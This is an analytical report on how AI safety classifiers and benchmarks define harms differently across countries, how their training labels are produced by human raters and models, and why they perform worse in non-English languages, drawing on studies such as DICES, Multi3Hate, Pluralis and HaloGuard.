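AILuminate prohibits demeaning or dehumanizing people for their "sensitive personal characteristics". Ghosh and colleagues give examples of characteristics the phrase excludes (profession, political affiliation and criminal history) but none that it includes. Llama Guard 3 instead lists eleven characteristics that it includes: caste, race, ethnicity, colour, national origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, serious disease and disability.

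Tattle started from a UN definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people for who they are, and applied it to groups that included caste, class, region, tribe, political opinion, appearance and age. Its annotators then recorded the main target of each hate prompt:

| Main target | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Religion | 228 |
| Women | 178 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 135 |
| Caste | 131 |
| Region | 84 |
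| Adivasi or other tribal people | 64 |
| Politics | 35 |
| Mental illness or disability | 27 |
| Feminist ideology | 17 |
| Men | 14 |
| Other | 87 |

The largest groups all appear on Llama Guard 3's list. The counts show which targets came to mind for people who deal with abuse in Hindi. They don't measure how common each kind of hatred is in India, because they depend on whom Tattle invited and how many variants its team made from each template.

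Llama Guard 3's list includes caste, but a classifier can still miss an attack based on it. One of Tattle's experts described a post on X that falsely accused B. R. Ambedkar of rape. Ambedkar led the drafting of India's constitution and is a hero to Dalits, the people whom the caste system treated as untouchable. The post was an attempt to disparage Dalits. AILuminate's defamation rule explicitly allows false and damaging claims about people who have been dead for at least 25 years. Ambedkar died in 1956, so a chatbot that repeated the claim would not break that rule. An annotator or classifier would find a violation of the hate rule only if it recognized the attack on Ambedkar as an attack on Dalits.

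Class is not on Llama Guard 3's list, and AILuminate's exception for profession makes class harder to protect. An annotator following the AILuminate rule could accept a reply that called sanitation workers filthy by nature, on the grounds that it demeaned them for their job. In India, Dalits have long done most of that work, so the insult could also be about caste. The exception seems reasonable for jokes about lawyers, but it works less well where birth has largely determined people's occupations.

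AILuminate and Tattle disagree on political opinion. AILuminate lets a chatbot demean people for their political affiliation, so it could do what some of Tattle's 35 political prompts request and still comply with the standard. The exception is reasonable because a rule against demeaning a party's supporters could easily suppress satire and harsh criticism. But where parties follow religious or ethnic lines, an insult to a party's voters may be an insult to their community. The written rule provides no way to tell political insults from communal ones.

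Tattle also looked at a sample of Hindi prompts that another supplier had written for MLCommons. Several of the hate prompts described prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hatred in India. Tattle concluded that the supplier had translated them from American English. A chatbot that refused all of these prompts could still produce abuse of Dalits or Muslims.

The same supplier's prompts on sex-related crimes were more relevant because they described acts that also happen in India, though they left out many Indian practices, settings and family relationships. This suggests that tests of hate transfer less well between places than tests of sexual violence, since an assault is recognizable in most places but a slur or stereotype may mean nothing a few hundred miles away. Tattle saw only a sample from one supplier, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

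### Drugs, and advice without a disclaimer

Llama Guard 3 and 4 list "creating or using regulated substances" as an example of a drug crime. Read literally, this includes a patient who takes prescribed morphine. A sensible reader would exclude the patient because the heading is "drug crimes", but whether the classifier does so depends on its training. AILuminate adds the word "unlawfully", which excludes the patient but does not specify which country's drug law applies.

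AILuminate's guidance prevents some of these disputes. It lets a chatbot give general information of the kind a search engine would return, unless the user shows malicious intent. An overview of cannabis laws or of how the plant grows should therefore be acceptable everywhere. The choice of legal system matters once the chatbot gives detailed help or encourages someone to act.

Neither AILuminate's disclaimer rule for specialized advice nor Llama Guard 3's definition distinguishes the right country's law from the wrong one's. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant in Mumbai how much notice a landlord must give, but uses the New York rule and adds that the tenant should consult a lawyer. The reply passes under AILuminate because it includes a disclaimer and annotators are instructed not to assess accuracy. Under Llama Guard 3, the reply is unsafe because it contains specialized legal advice, and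 the definition has no exception for disclaimers. A reply giving the correct Mumbai rule would be unsafe too.

Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate can give opposite verdicts on the same statement about elections. Suppose a chatbot says people can vote in national elections at 16, which is true in Austria and false in France. Llama Guard 3's elections category covers factually incorrect information, so its verdict should depend on where the user votes. AILuminate's verdict depends on whether the reply includes a disclaimer, so the false statement passes in France if it has one, and the true statement fails in Austria if it doesn't. AILuminate's rule is easier to apply consistently, but it lets through the false statement, which could do the most damage. Meta acknowledges that its elections category may require up-to-date factual knowledge and recommends more complex systems where accuracy matters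 a great deal.

A disclaimer or a referral can also meet the rule without helping the user. Tattle's experts found that when a prompt mentioned self-harm or domestic violence, a chatbot referred users to services in other countries, which are no use to people in India. Tattle acknowledged that such a reply was not, strictly speaking, unsafe, but thought the safeguard was failing Indian users.

### A benchmark that names the place

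Pluralis, a benchmark MLCommons released in July 2026, specifies the place for each test. Parrish and colleagues collected 6,448 prompts in eight languages from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Almost half come from Singapore. Pluralis shows what changes when the person judging a reply knows where the user is, but it tests chatbots that can read images, so it doesn't measure how often safety classifiers make mistakes.

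Each reply is rated for safety and for cultural appropriateness. A reply is unsafe if it encourages or enables harm, illegal acts or physical danger, given the law and social conditions of the place. It is culturally inappropriate if it fails to respect local values, etiquette or taboos. Advice to pack an e-cigarette is therefore unsafe for Taiwan and India as well as Singapore, while advice to give a clock as a gift is safe but inappropriate in Chinese culture.

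Parrish and colleagues built an automated judge from several language models to rate replies in bulk. Its input includes the prompt, the picture, a description of the picture, the reply and the place. Because the place is given, "illegal" refers to a particular body of law, although the judge still needs accurate information about that law.

Parrish and colleagues tested three open-weight chatbots, whose names they withheld, using one reply per prompt. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The table gives each chatbot's best and worst scores across 14 combinations of place and language.

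| Chatbot | Safety | Cultural appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| A (over 100 billion parameters) | 0 to 0.20 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| B (20 to 100 billion) | 0 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.46 |
| C (10 to 20 billion) | 0 to 0.64 | 0.13 to 1.00 |

All three chatbots did worse on appropriateness than on safety in all 14 combinations, although sometimes only slightly. For the English prompts from Pakistan, chatbot A had a perfect safety score of 0 but an appropriateness score of 0.41, so a test of safety alone would have shown no problem.

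The individual scores are uncertain. Many appear to rest on a few dozen replies or fewer (0.0455, for example, is 1 in 22), so one verdict can change a score noticeably. Parrish and colleagues also convert the scores into grades. When they allow for disagreement among the judge's component models, each chatbot's overall grades span at least two levels.

On the chatbots that broke the rules least often, the judge also missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human raters found. True safety scores could therefore be considerably worse than those in the table, and the gap between safety and appropriateness may be smaller.

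Some of the worst scores may have little to do with culture. On appropriateness, Chatbot C scored 0.13 for Pakistan's English prompts and a worse 0.88 for the Urdu versions. Across the three chatbots, 29% of the Urdu replies were seriously ungrammatical and often gibberish, compared with none of the English replies. A garbled answer may offend people, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot misunderstands Pakistani customs.

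People who know a place don't always agree on the verdict either. Three raters with experience of the place judged each reply in the human sample, and Parrish and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Parrish and colleagues take this as evidence that a country is too coarse a unit, since religion, region, class and age divide people within it. They also expect future versions to need fresh ratings because norms and laws change.

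### Child sexual abuse images, where laws agree most

Some hazards depend much less on place. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most of the world, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. AILuminate's definition for chatbot replies covers the sexual abuse of "people under the age of 18", so an annotator doesn't have to look up a national age of consent. The definitions in Llama Guard 3 and 4 refer only to "children", which leaves the age open.

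OpenAI released a free classifier for images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that vetted organizations can send it images through OpenAI's remote interface and receive results. They don't get the weights, so the classifier is not open in the sense that Llama Guard is. An obvious argument for this restriction is that offenders could use a downloadable copy to check which images the classifier misses.

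OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier, covering its definitions, its performance by demographic group and its known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues, who had previously called for such disclosure, welcomed the card because developers in this field have disclosed very little. They say no other developer of these classifiers publishes a model card.

Even laws on child abuse images differ in how they treat AI-generated images and drawings. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated abuse images in which no real child appears, according to YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026). The judges separately urged the Supreme Court to change the law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* also warns that synthetic images expose gaps in statutory definitions. Britain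 bans many sexual drawings of children, while Japan's law on possession excludes manga and animation.

OpenAI's classifier gives a separate signal for images that AI may have generated. This could help a platform handle the legal difference, for instance by sending those images to a reviewer who knows the local law. SafetyKit, a company that tried the classifier before release, found that it caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. A platform may want to remove such material even where it is legal, but it needs a legal basis to report it to the police. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* leaves developers responsible for making sure their users comply with applicable laws.

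Access to the classifier also depends on a US institution. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organization seeking approval must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. ROOST offers a free tool that does both. A platform in Kenya could meet the condition without paying, but it would need a way to report to NCMEC even if Kenyan law required it to report somewhere else.

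NCMEC also gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are typical, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected, even though the definition applies equally to every child. The tags follow US racial categories, which Rodriguez and colleagues note do not measure physical appearance, so the figures don't show which children in India or Brazil the classifier is most likely to miss.

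## Who labels the training examples

Two classifiers built to the same written policy can give different verdicts, because each learns how to apply the policy from its labelled examples. AILuminate's self-harm rule, for example, prohibits encouraging disordered eating but allows encouraging actions "for which self-harm is not the desired result". Suppose a user asks for help with a seven-day religious fast and the chatbot supplies a schedule. One team of annotators might label the reply unsafe because a week without food is dangerous, while another might label it safe because the user's aim is devotion. A classifier trained on enough of these labels will learn its team's answer, and an operator could not discover the difference by comparing the written policies.

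### Where Llama Guard's labels came from

Inan and colleagues started from conversations that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots less harmful. They kept only the first human message of each conversation. An internal version of Llama then wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, whose members specialize in provoking models into bad behaviour, labelled the prompt and the reply separately as safe or unsafe and assigned a category to each. After discarding badly formatted examples, Meta had 13,997 prompt-reply pairs.

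Meta trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the pairs, which included only about 67 prompts on suicide and self-harm, and tested it on the rest. The same red team labelled both sets, so Llama Guard's high score on that test mainly shows how well it learned the team's judgments.

Inan and colleagues don't give the labellers' number, countries, languages or pay. They also don't say how many people labelled each prompt-response pair or what happened when labellers disagreed. The labellers were red-teamers, who probably recognize disguised requests better than most people do. But they all worked for one company, and nothing published shows whether their sense of what is hateful or obscene resembles that of the people whose messages Llama Guard now checks.

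### What other developers disclose

MLCommons hired two companies to label a sample of prompts and replies, and used the labels to train the automatic judge that grades chatbots in AILuminate. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Ghosh and colleagues told the raters to set personal views aside, treat truly ambiguous content as benign, and flag cases they could not decide. MLCommons keeps the training data secret so that developers can't use it to game the benchmark. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

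The table shows what four releases disclose about the people who labeled their data. Pluralis is a benchmark rather than a classifier, but it shows how much a developer could publish about its labelers.

| Release | Source of the labels | People involved | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Meta's in-house red team | Number, country and language not stated | Not stated |
| AILuminate v1.0 | Raters from two contracted companies | Three per item; total number and countries not stated | Not stated |
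| Qwen3Guard | Mostly Qwen models, checked against a small set labelled by people | Not described | Not stated |
| Pluralis v0.1 | Contracted raters, research partners and volunteers | Includes 12 in India, 18 in South Korea and 15 in Singapore | Some paid, some volunteers |

Parrish and colleagues also give the raters' ages, cities and, for India, religions. All eight raters in the Hindi and Tamil groups were Hindu, while the four who worked in English were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. These details show that no Muslim judged the Hindi replies, even those about Islam. The disclosure is incomplete because some of the details come from a voluntary survey that only 34 of 107 contributors answered. Nine of the Korean raters, eight of them graduate students, also co-wrote the paper.

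Pay rates are easier to find in academic papers. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) paid raters £10.65 an hour, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) paid $15. Paying raters by the item can also affect the labels, because it gives them a reason to hurry.

### What a majority vote removes

Most developers who collect several labels for an example keep only the majority's answer. Suppose that 30% of the people who might be hired as raters find a certain phrase harmful. If p is that share and the developer picks three raters independently, the chance that at least two of them call the phrase harmful is

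$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If 30% of the rater pool holds a minority view and three raters are chosen at random, the chance that at least two of them hold that view and decide the label by majority vote is 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%. With five raters, at least three have to hold it, and the chance falls to 16.3%. Adding raters therefore makes the label more likely to reflect the majority's view.

| Share of possible raters who find the phrase harmful | Labelled harmful by three raters | Labelled harmful by five raters |
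|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |

The first row shows why developers like majority votes. If the 10% are people who clicked the wrong button, taking the majority vote of three raters reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if the 10% belong to a religious minority and understand an insult that the others miss, the same vote reduces the chance of labeling the insult correctly from 10% to 2.8%, because it treats a minority judgment the same way as a mistake.

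The label also depends on where the developer recruits raters. If 70% of people in one city and 10% in another find a phrase harmful, a majority vote of three raters will label it harmful 78.4% of the time in the first city and 2.8% in the second. Developers recruiting in either city could follow the same policy and report the same procedure.

Keeping the individual votes would preserve some of this information. A well-calibrated classifier trained on every vote would score the original phrase at about 0.30, and an operator who wanted to protect the minority could set the threshold at 0.25 to flag it. If the classifier were trained on the verdicts of three-person panels instead, it would score the phrase at about 0.22, and the phrase would not be flagged at the same threshold.

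### How far groups of raters differ

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, studied disagreement over chatbot safety with far more raters per example than usual. They recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age and by race or ethnicity. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe.

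Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the conversations. Their label conflicted with the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd safe in 30% of all cases, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Switching from experts to a crowd could therefore change about a third of the labels, mostly from unsafe to safe, which would make the resulting classifier more permissive. Disagreement would presumably be less common for ordinary conversations, since the researchers had chosen provocative ones.

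DICES also has a larger set of 990 conversations with raters in India and the United States, but Aroyo and colleagues concentrate on the American set. *Multi3Hate* gives a clearer comparison between countries. Bui and colleagues took 300 memes from an English-language website and produced versions in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, with native speakers correcting machine translations of the captions. They hired 445 people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China to label the memes using a UN definition of hate speech. At least five people from the relevant country labelled each version, and the majority decided its final label.

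On average, two countries' labels for a meme matched 74% of the time. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany (78%) and lowest between the United States and India (67%). All five countries' labels matched for only 44% of the memes. American raters labelled 51% of the memes hate speech, while Chinese raters labelled 63% that way. One meme joked about New Year in Cologne, where hundreds of people reported sexual offences on New Year's Eve in 2015. Only the German raters labelled it hate speech.

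Nationality explains only part of this disagreement. When Bui and colleagues formed groups of five at random from all the countries, two such groups agreed on about 79% of the memes. The average for pairs of countries was only five points lower, and three of the ten pairs did not differ significantly from random groups. The gap was much larger on some subjects. American and Chinese labels matched only 42% of the time on memes about transgender people, although that category probably contains only about 20 memes.

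Translation could account for some of the differences in *Multi3Hate*. The earlier *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) avoided this problem by comparing labels from several countries for the same English posts. Raters from culturally close countries agreed more than random groups of raters did, and raters from culturally distant countries agreed less. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others.

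Recent American studies suggest that broad demographic groups predict individual judgments poorly. For *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts and asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm), following their own values. Ratings were higher among people who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and more educated people. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts, such as a threat to a child, explained 27%.

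A person's own past ratings were more informative than the group's average ratings. Given 100 of one person's ratings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's averages instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale, since some people give high numbers to everything. Even so, a developer who hired equal numbers of men and women, or of liberals and conservatives, would capture only a little of the variation in what people consider harmful.

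Li and colleagues also compared the ratings with the output of the open classifier WildGuard. Its safe or unsafe labels, converted to 0 or 100, differed from people's ratings by 40.3 points on average, slightly more than random numbers did (38.6). This test puts any classifier that gives only yes/no answers at a disadvantage, because a rating of 50 is 50 points from both 0 and 100. Using WildGuard's probabilities instead reduced the error to 36.4 points, but GPT-4.1's error was only 26.3 points, even though it was not given any ratings.

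*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that demographics also measurably affected how workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, applied labels for harmful content to social media posts about US elections. Satire was an exception, with low agreement in every group, apparently because the category was unclear.

### Values, unclear rules and mistakes

A developer who wants to respect differences in values still has to remove careless work. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters, about 15%, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed suggests carelessness but doesn't prove it, because someone with firm views may also decide quickly. The researchers acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error and poorly designed questions.

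Another approach is to ask people why raters disagreed. Bui and colleagues recruited seven people with ties to both India and the United States, showed them memes that raters in the two countries had labeled differently, and sorted their explanations into themes. About 85% of the explanations concerned likely cultural differences, such as social norms, sensitivity about minorities, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Another 10% concerned ambiguity and 5% language errors. But these people were explaining other raters' labels, and the researchers had chosen them for their knowledge of both cultures, so they may have attributed careless labels to culture.

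Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer raters' reasons from the labels alone. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as a false claim or a chatbot that asks a follow-up question.
2. A simple statistical model finds the combinations of concepts that best predict one rater's "unsafe" labels.
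3. The researchers compare those combinations with the ones that predict the experts' labels.

To test a method for inferring raters' rules, researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as two raters, one who considered weapons safe and one who considered drugs safe. The inferred rules correctly showed this difference. The researchers then applied the method to the DICES dataset and found several kinds of disagreement among raters, which need different remedies.

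Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. The task was to judge the reply, so these labels were mistakes, and clearer instructions could prevent them. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging an offensive remark. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough.

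A third kind of disagreement seemed to follow differences between groups of raters. When a user argued that the Earth is flat, the chatbot responded kindly and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled the reply unsafe, and those with no more than a high school education labelled it safe.

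These group findings are tentative. Comparing many groups on 350 conversations will turn up some differences by chance, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused these differences. They also report using all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so some patterns may come from raters who weren't paying attention.

The study found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group objects. This would protect people who see a harm that others miss. But their method only identifies reasons to call a conversation unsafe, so it can't represent a group that finds the majority too strict. As more groups' objections were added, the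 classifier would block more speech, including harmless speech that outsiders misread.

### Labels written by other models

Human labels are expensive, and models now produce most of the labels in large training sets. The Qwen Team had about 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard, some written by people and others by models. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several Qwen models labelled the examples that had no labels, and the team combined their answers by voting. The combined labels scored an F1 above 0.9 on a small set that people had labelled. The team then used another Qwen model to correct labels that looked wrong.

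The people who labelled that small set had a large influence, because their judgments served as the reference for all the rest. Their number, countries and instructions are unknown. The Qwen Team created the "controversial" label by training stricter and looser versions of the classifier and marking the examples on which they differed, so the label doesn't record disagreement between people. A joke that Indians and Americans disagree about gets the label only if the two versions also classify it differently.

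*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier from the US company Astroware AI and an Indian institute, takes the use of models further. Its developers wrote what they call a constitution, with 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories, and had a language model generate examples for each subcategory. The model wrote a harmful prompt and then a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the classifier would learn to recognize intent rather than alarming words. Each prompt's label was set before the text was written, so nobody needed to decide whether the finished prompt was harmful. The norms therefore come from the constitution and from what the model produces when asked for a harmful request.

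The developers also reviewed the harmful prompts that HaloGuard seemed to miss in public tests and concluded that most were mislabelled. That is plausible, given how often raters misread the DICES task. But a prompt can also look mislabelled because the people who built the test defined harm differently. A developer who checks such cases against its own constitution will tend to count differences in policy as labelling errors.

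*Multi3Hate* gives the most direct evidence about whose judgments models reproduce. Bui and colleagues had five large models that can read images label the memes. Agreement was highest with the American labels in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input format, and lowest with the Indian labels in 30. On the English memes, GPT-4o's labels matched the American ones 75.8% of the time and the Indian ones 63.1%. Writing the instructions in the local language had little effect, and naming the country generally lowered agreement slightly.

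On the Chinese versions of the memes, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, a model built in China, also matched the American labels more often (about 67% of the time) than the Chinese labels (about 60%). Developers therefore can't assume that a Chinese model will reflect Chinese judgments.

Part of the explanation may be that Americans flagged the fewest memes, so a model that rarely labeled anything hateful would match them best. This can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o agreed more with the Chinese raters, who flagged the most, than with the Indian raters. The study covers memes and models from 2024, so it doesn't show that the newer text models behind Qwen3Guard's labels have the same leaning, but it gives developers a good reason to check.

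Models do have one clear advantage, which is that they agreed with one another more than human raters did in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. The paper also found that a vote among models from different families worked better than any single model. But when Oesterling and colleagues had five models from OpenAI and Alibaba label replies about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. They estimate that if human raters vary at least as much, a new team of raters could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels.

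Voting among models also protects against labeling errors less than the earlier calculation suggests, because it assumes the raters are independent. Models from one family learn from much of the same data, so they may all miss the same caste insult. In that case, taking five votes would not correct the label.

### The case for uniform rules

Ghosh and colleagues argue that raters should follow the same rules and set aside their own opinions. The strongest reason is that an operator can read and object to a written policy, but not to the private opinions of three unknown raters. Uniform rules should also make the classifier more predictable, since similar messages would get similar labels.

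Some of the evidence for disagreement doesn't count against this view. Li and colleagues told people to use their own values, so differences were to be expected. The two studies of hate speech gave raters only a general definition, and a detailed policy might have led them to agree much more.

Other results suggest that written rules achieve only part of what their defenders hope. The DICES raters answered specific questions, but their majority verdict still differed from the experts' in a third of cases. The Pluralis raters had only moderate agreement in India, Pakistan and Taiwan, even with written standards to consult. Ghosh and colleagues want clearer guidelines, more meetings with raters and more ratings for each reply. None of these studies gave detailed rules to one group and a bare definition to a similar group, which would be the most direct test.

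High agreement among raters doesn't prove that the labels suit everyone. Three raters from the same city may agree because they share a custom that the policy never mentions. Telling them to ignore their personal views won't help if they don't recognize the custom as a personal view.

Rules work best when they settle a question that raters have disagreed about. In DICES, raters disagreed over replies in which the chatbot changed the subject after a user made an offensive remark. A policy rule allowing such replies would probably have removed much of that disagreement. It would also have overruled the raters who thought the chatbot should object, but an operator could have read the rule and decided whether to accept it.

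## Why classifiers work less well outside English

A classifier can fail in another language because of weak detection, meaning it can't process the text well enough to recognize a threat or an insult. It can also fail because of a difference in norms, when it interprets the text correctly but applies a rule that local people would not have chosen. If a classifier passes a Polish message full of swear words, it may not recognize the words, or it may have no rule against swearing. More Polish training text would help with the first problem but not the second, and most published scores don't distinguish between them.

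### Too little text, split into too many pieces

A safety classifier gets most of its knowledge of a language from the general-purpose model its developer started with. Meta warns that gaps in the training text of Llama Guard 3's base model may limit how well the classifier works in languages other than English.

The amount of text available varies greatly between languages. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists how much text MADLAD-400, a public collection of web text, holds for ten African languages. Swahili has about 2,400 megabytes and Hausa 630. Oromo, which has about 37 million speakers, has 88 megabytes. Wolof has 5, roughly the size of Shakespeare's complete works.

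Further training on text in African languages seems to help. The best open model in Azime and colleagues' tests was a general-purpose model that had this training. It averaged an F1 of 90.6 out of 100 at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the ten languages, far above most dedicated safety classifiers.

Language also affects how a model's tokenizer splits a message into tokens. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which favours letter sequences common in the text its developers built it from. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in Amharic or Odia may take several, some of them only fragments of a letter. The model then has to detect a threat from pieces it has rarely processed together. Long messages also reach a model's length limit sooner. The open classifier HaloGuard, for example, has a limit of 1,200 tokens. If a message takes 400 tokens in English and 1,600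 in another language, a quarter of the longer version falls outside the limit unless the operator checks the message in sections.

There is little evidence on how much token splitting matters. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran 5,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages through two multilingual tokenizers, and neither had to replace any text with an "unknown" marker. This rules out one crude failure, but only for those two tokenizers, which don't belong to any of the chatbots in the study. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) built two Polish classifiers with vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens. The one with the larger vocabulary handled misplaced accents and swapped letters better, but it was also 3.6 times as big, so the vocabulary may not be the reason.

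### Safety examples written in English

Even a model that reads a language well needs examples of what to flag. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from one family of language-technology conferences. Of the relevant papers from 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered at least one other language. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they covered.

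NVIDIA's experiments in *CultureGuard* show the effect of this imbalance most clearly. Its English-only classifier and a version trained on translated examples started from the same Llama model. The English-only classifier averaged an F1 of 64.2 across eight multilingual tests, while the version trained on translated examples averaged 81.7.

A developer may not need examples in every language, though. NVIDIA trained classifiers on different numbers of languages and tested each on prompts in 17 languages. The average F1 was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. Most of the test languages, such as Italian, Korean and Danish, have plenty of text online, so the result doesn't show that four training languages would be enough for a language with much less, such as Wolof.

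### What translation does to abuse

Translating English examples is the cheap way to fill the gap, and *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how it can go wrong. HaloGuard's developers translated examples into 46 languages and found that models, by default, turned terse or slangy requests into polished, formal prose. A classifier trained on such text learns to recognize formally worded threats rather than terse or slangy ones. To correct this, the developers had the translating model state the tone of the original before translating it.

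Other problems were harder to fix. Models refused to translate some of the harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% per language and more in languages with little available text. A filter that searched for English phrases missed one refusal in Swahili, which ended up among the harmless examples. Another provider's model got stuck repeating itself in more than a quarter of its Yoruba output.

The developers also had a second model check that each translation of harmful text kept its original intent. In a trial on Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review had found accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so some of the languages most likely to have bad translations got the least checking.

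Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, asked people to check 50 examples in each of 16 languages. The reviewers gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100. Their majority verdicts on harmfulness also matched closely between the English and translated versions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). But the same three people judged both versions of an example, which would tend to make the verdicts match. Agreement among the three was only 0.46. The translations seem to have preserved the meaning, but the reviewers often disagreed about whether an example was harmful.

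Even a perfect translation of an English dataset will miss harms that the original didn't cover. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", an insult in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent whom the speaker considers too Westernized. Someone translating an American dataset into Malay would probably never come across it. Tattle's experts likewise had to write their own Hindi prompts about acid attacks and caste honour killings.

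Translated examples also have the same mix of subjects as the English data. The most common harms in Kumar and colleagues' translated data were nonviolent crime and hate, while those in the real multilingual conversations they added were sex crimes and sexual content.

### When a script becomes a warning sign

Adding foreign-language examples can also make a classifier flag harmless text. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt, so that both kinds appeared in every language.

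*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that this only partly solved the problem. The table gives the smaller model's errors by language group, along with the share of harmful examples in each group's training data.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
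| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |

The developers compare these false positive rates with 4.3% for English, which comes from separate English tests. The English row in the table is probably a fairer comparison. The published averages are consistent with counting each of the 17 languages in the PolyGuard test once, with Hindi as the only Indic language and Thai as the only Southeast Asian one. If so, the whole table comes from a single test, on which results for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are about as good as for English. The remaining problem would then be with Hindi and Thai rather than with non-Latin scripts in general.

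HaloGuard's developers attribute the many false positives in the two weakest language groups to a shortage of harmful examples. Their own figures don't support this, because the Chinese, Arabic-script and European groups had even smaller shares of harmful examples and far fewer false positives. One would also expect such a shortage to make a classifier more permissive. The cause remains unclear, but it isn't mainly model size, because a model five times larger still flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts in the Indic group.

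### What "supported" means

Developers say a classifier "supports" a language after quite different amounts of work. Kumar and colleagues point out that the first Llama Guard covered only English. For Llama Guard 3, Meta added examples in other languages, some from people and some synthetic, and claims support for English and the seven languages below. The scores are from Meta's internal test, which combines prompts and replies.

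| Language | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.943 | 3.6% |
| German | 0.877 | 3.2% |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 2.3% |
| Italian | 0.873 | 3.8% |
| Hindi | 0.871 | 5.0% |
| Portuguese | 0.860 | 6.0% |
| Thai | 0.834 | 3.0% |

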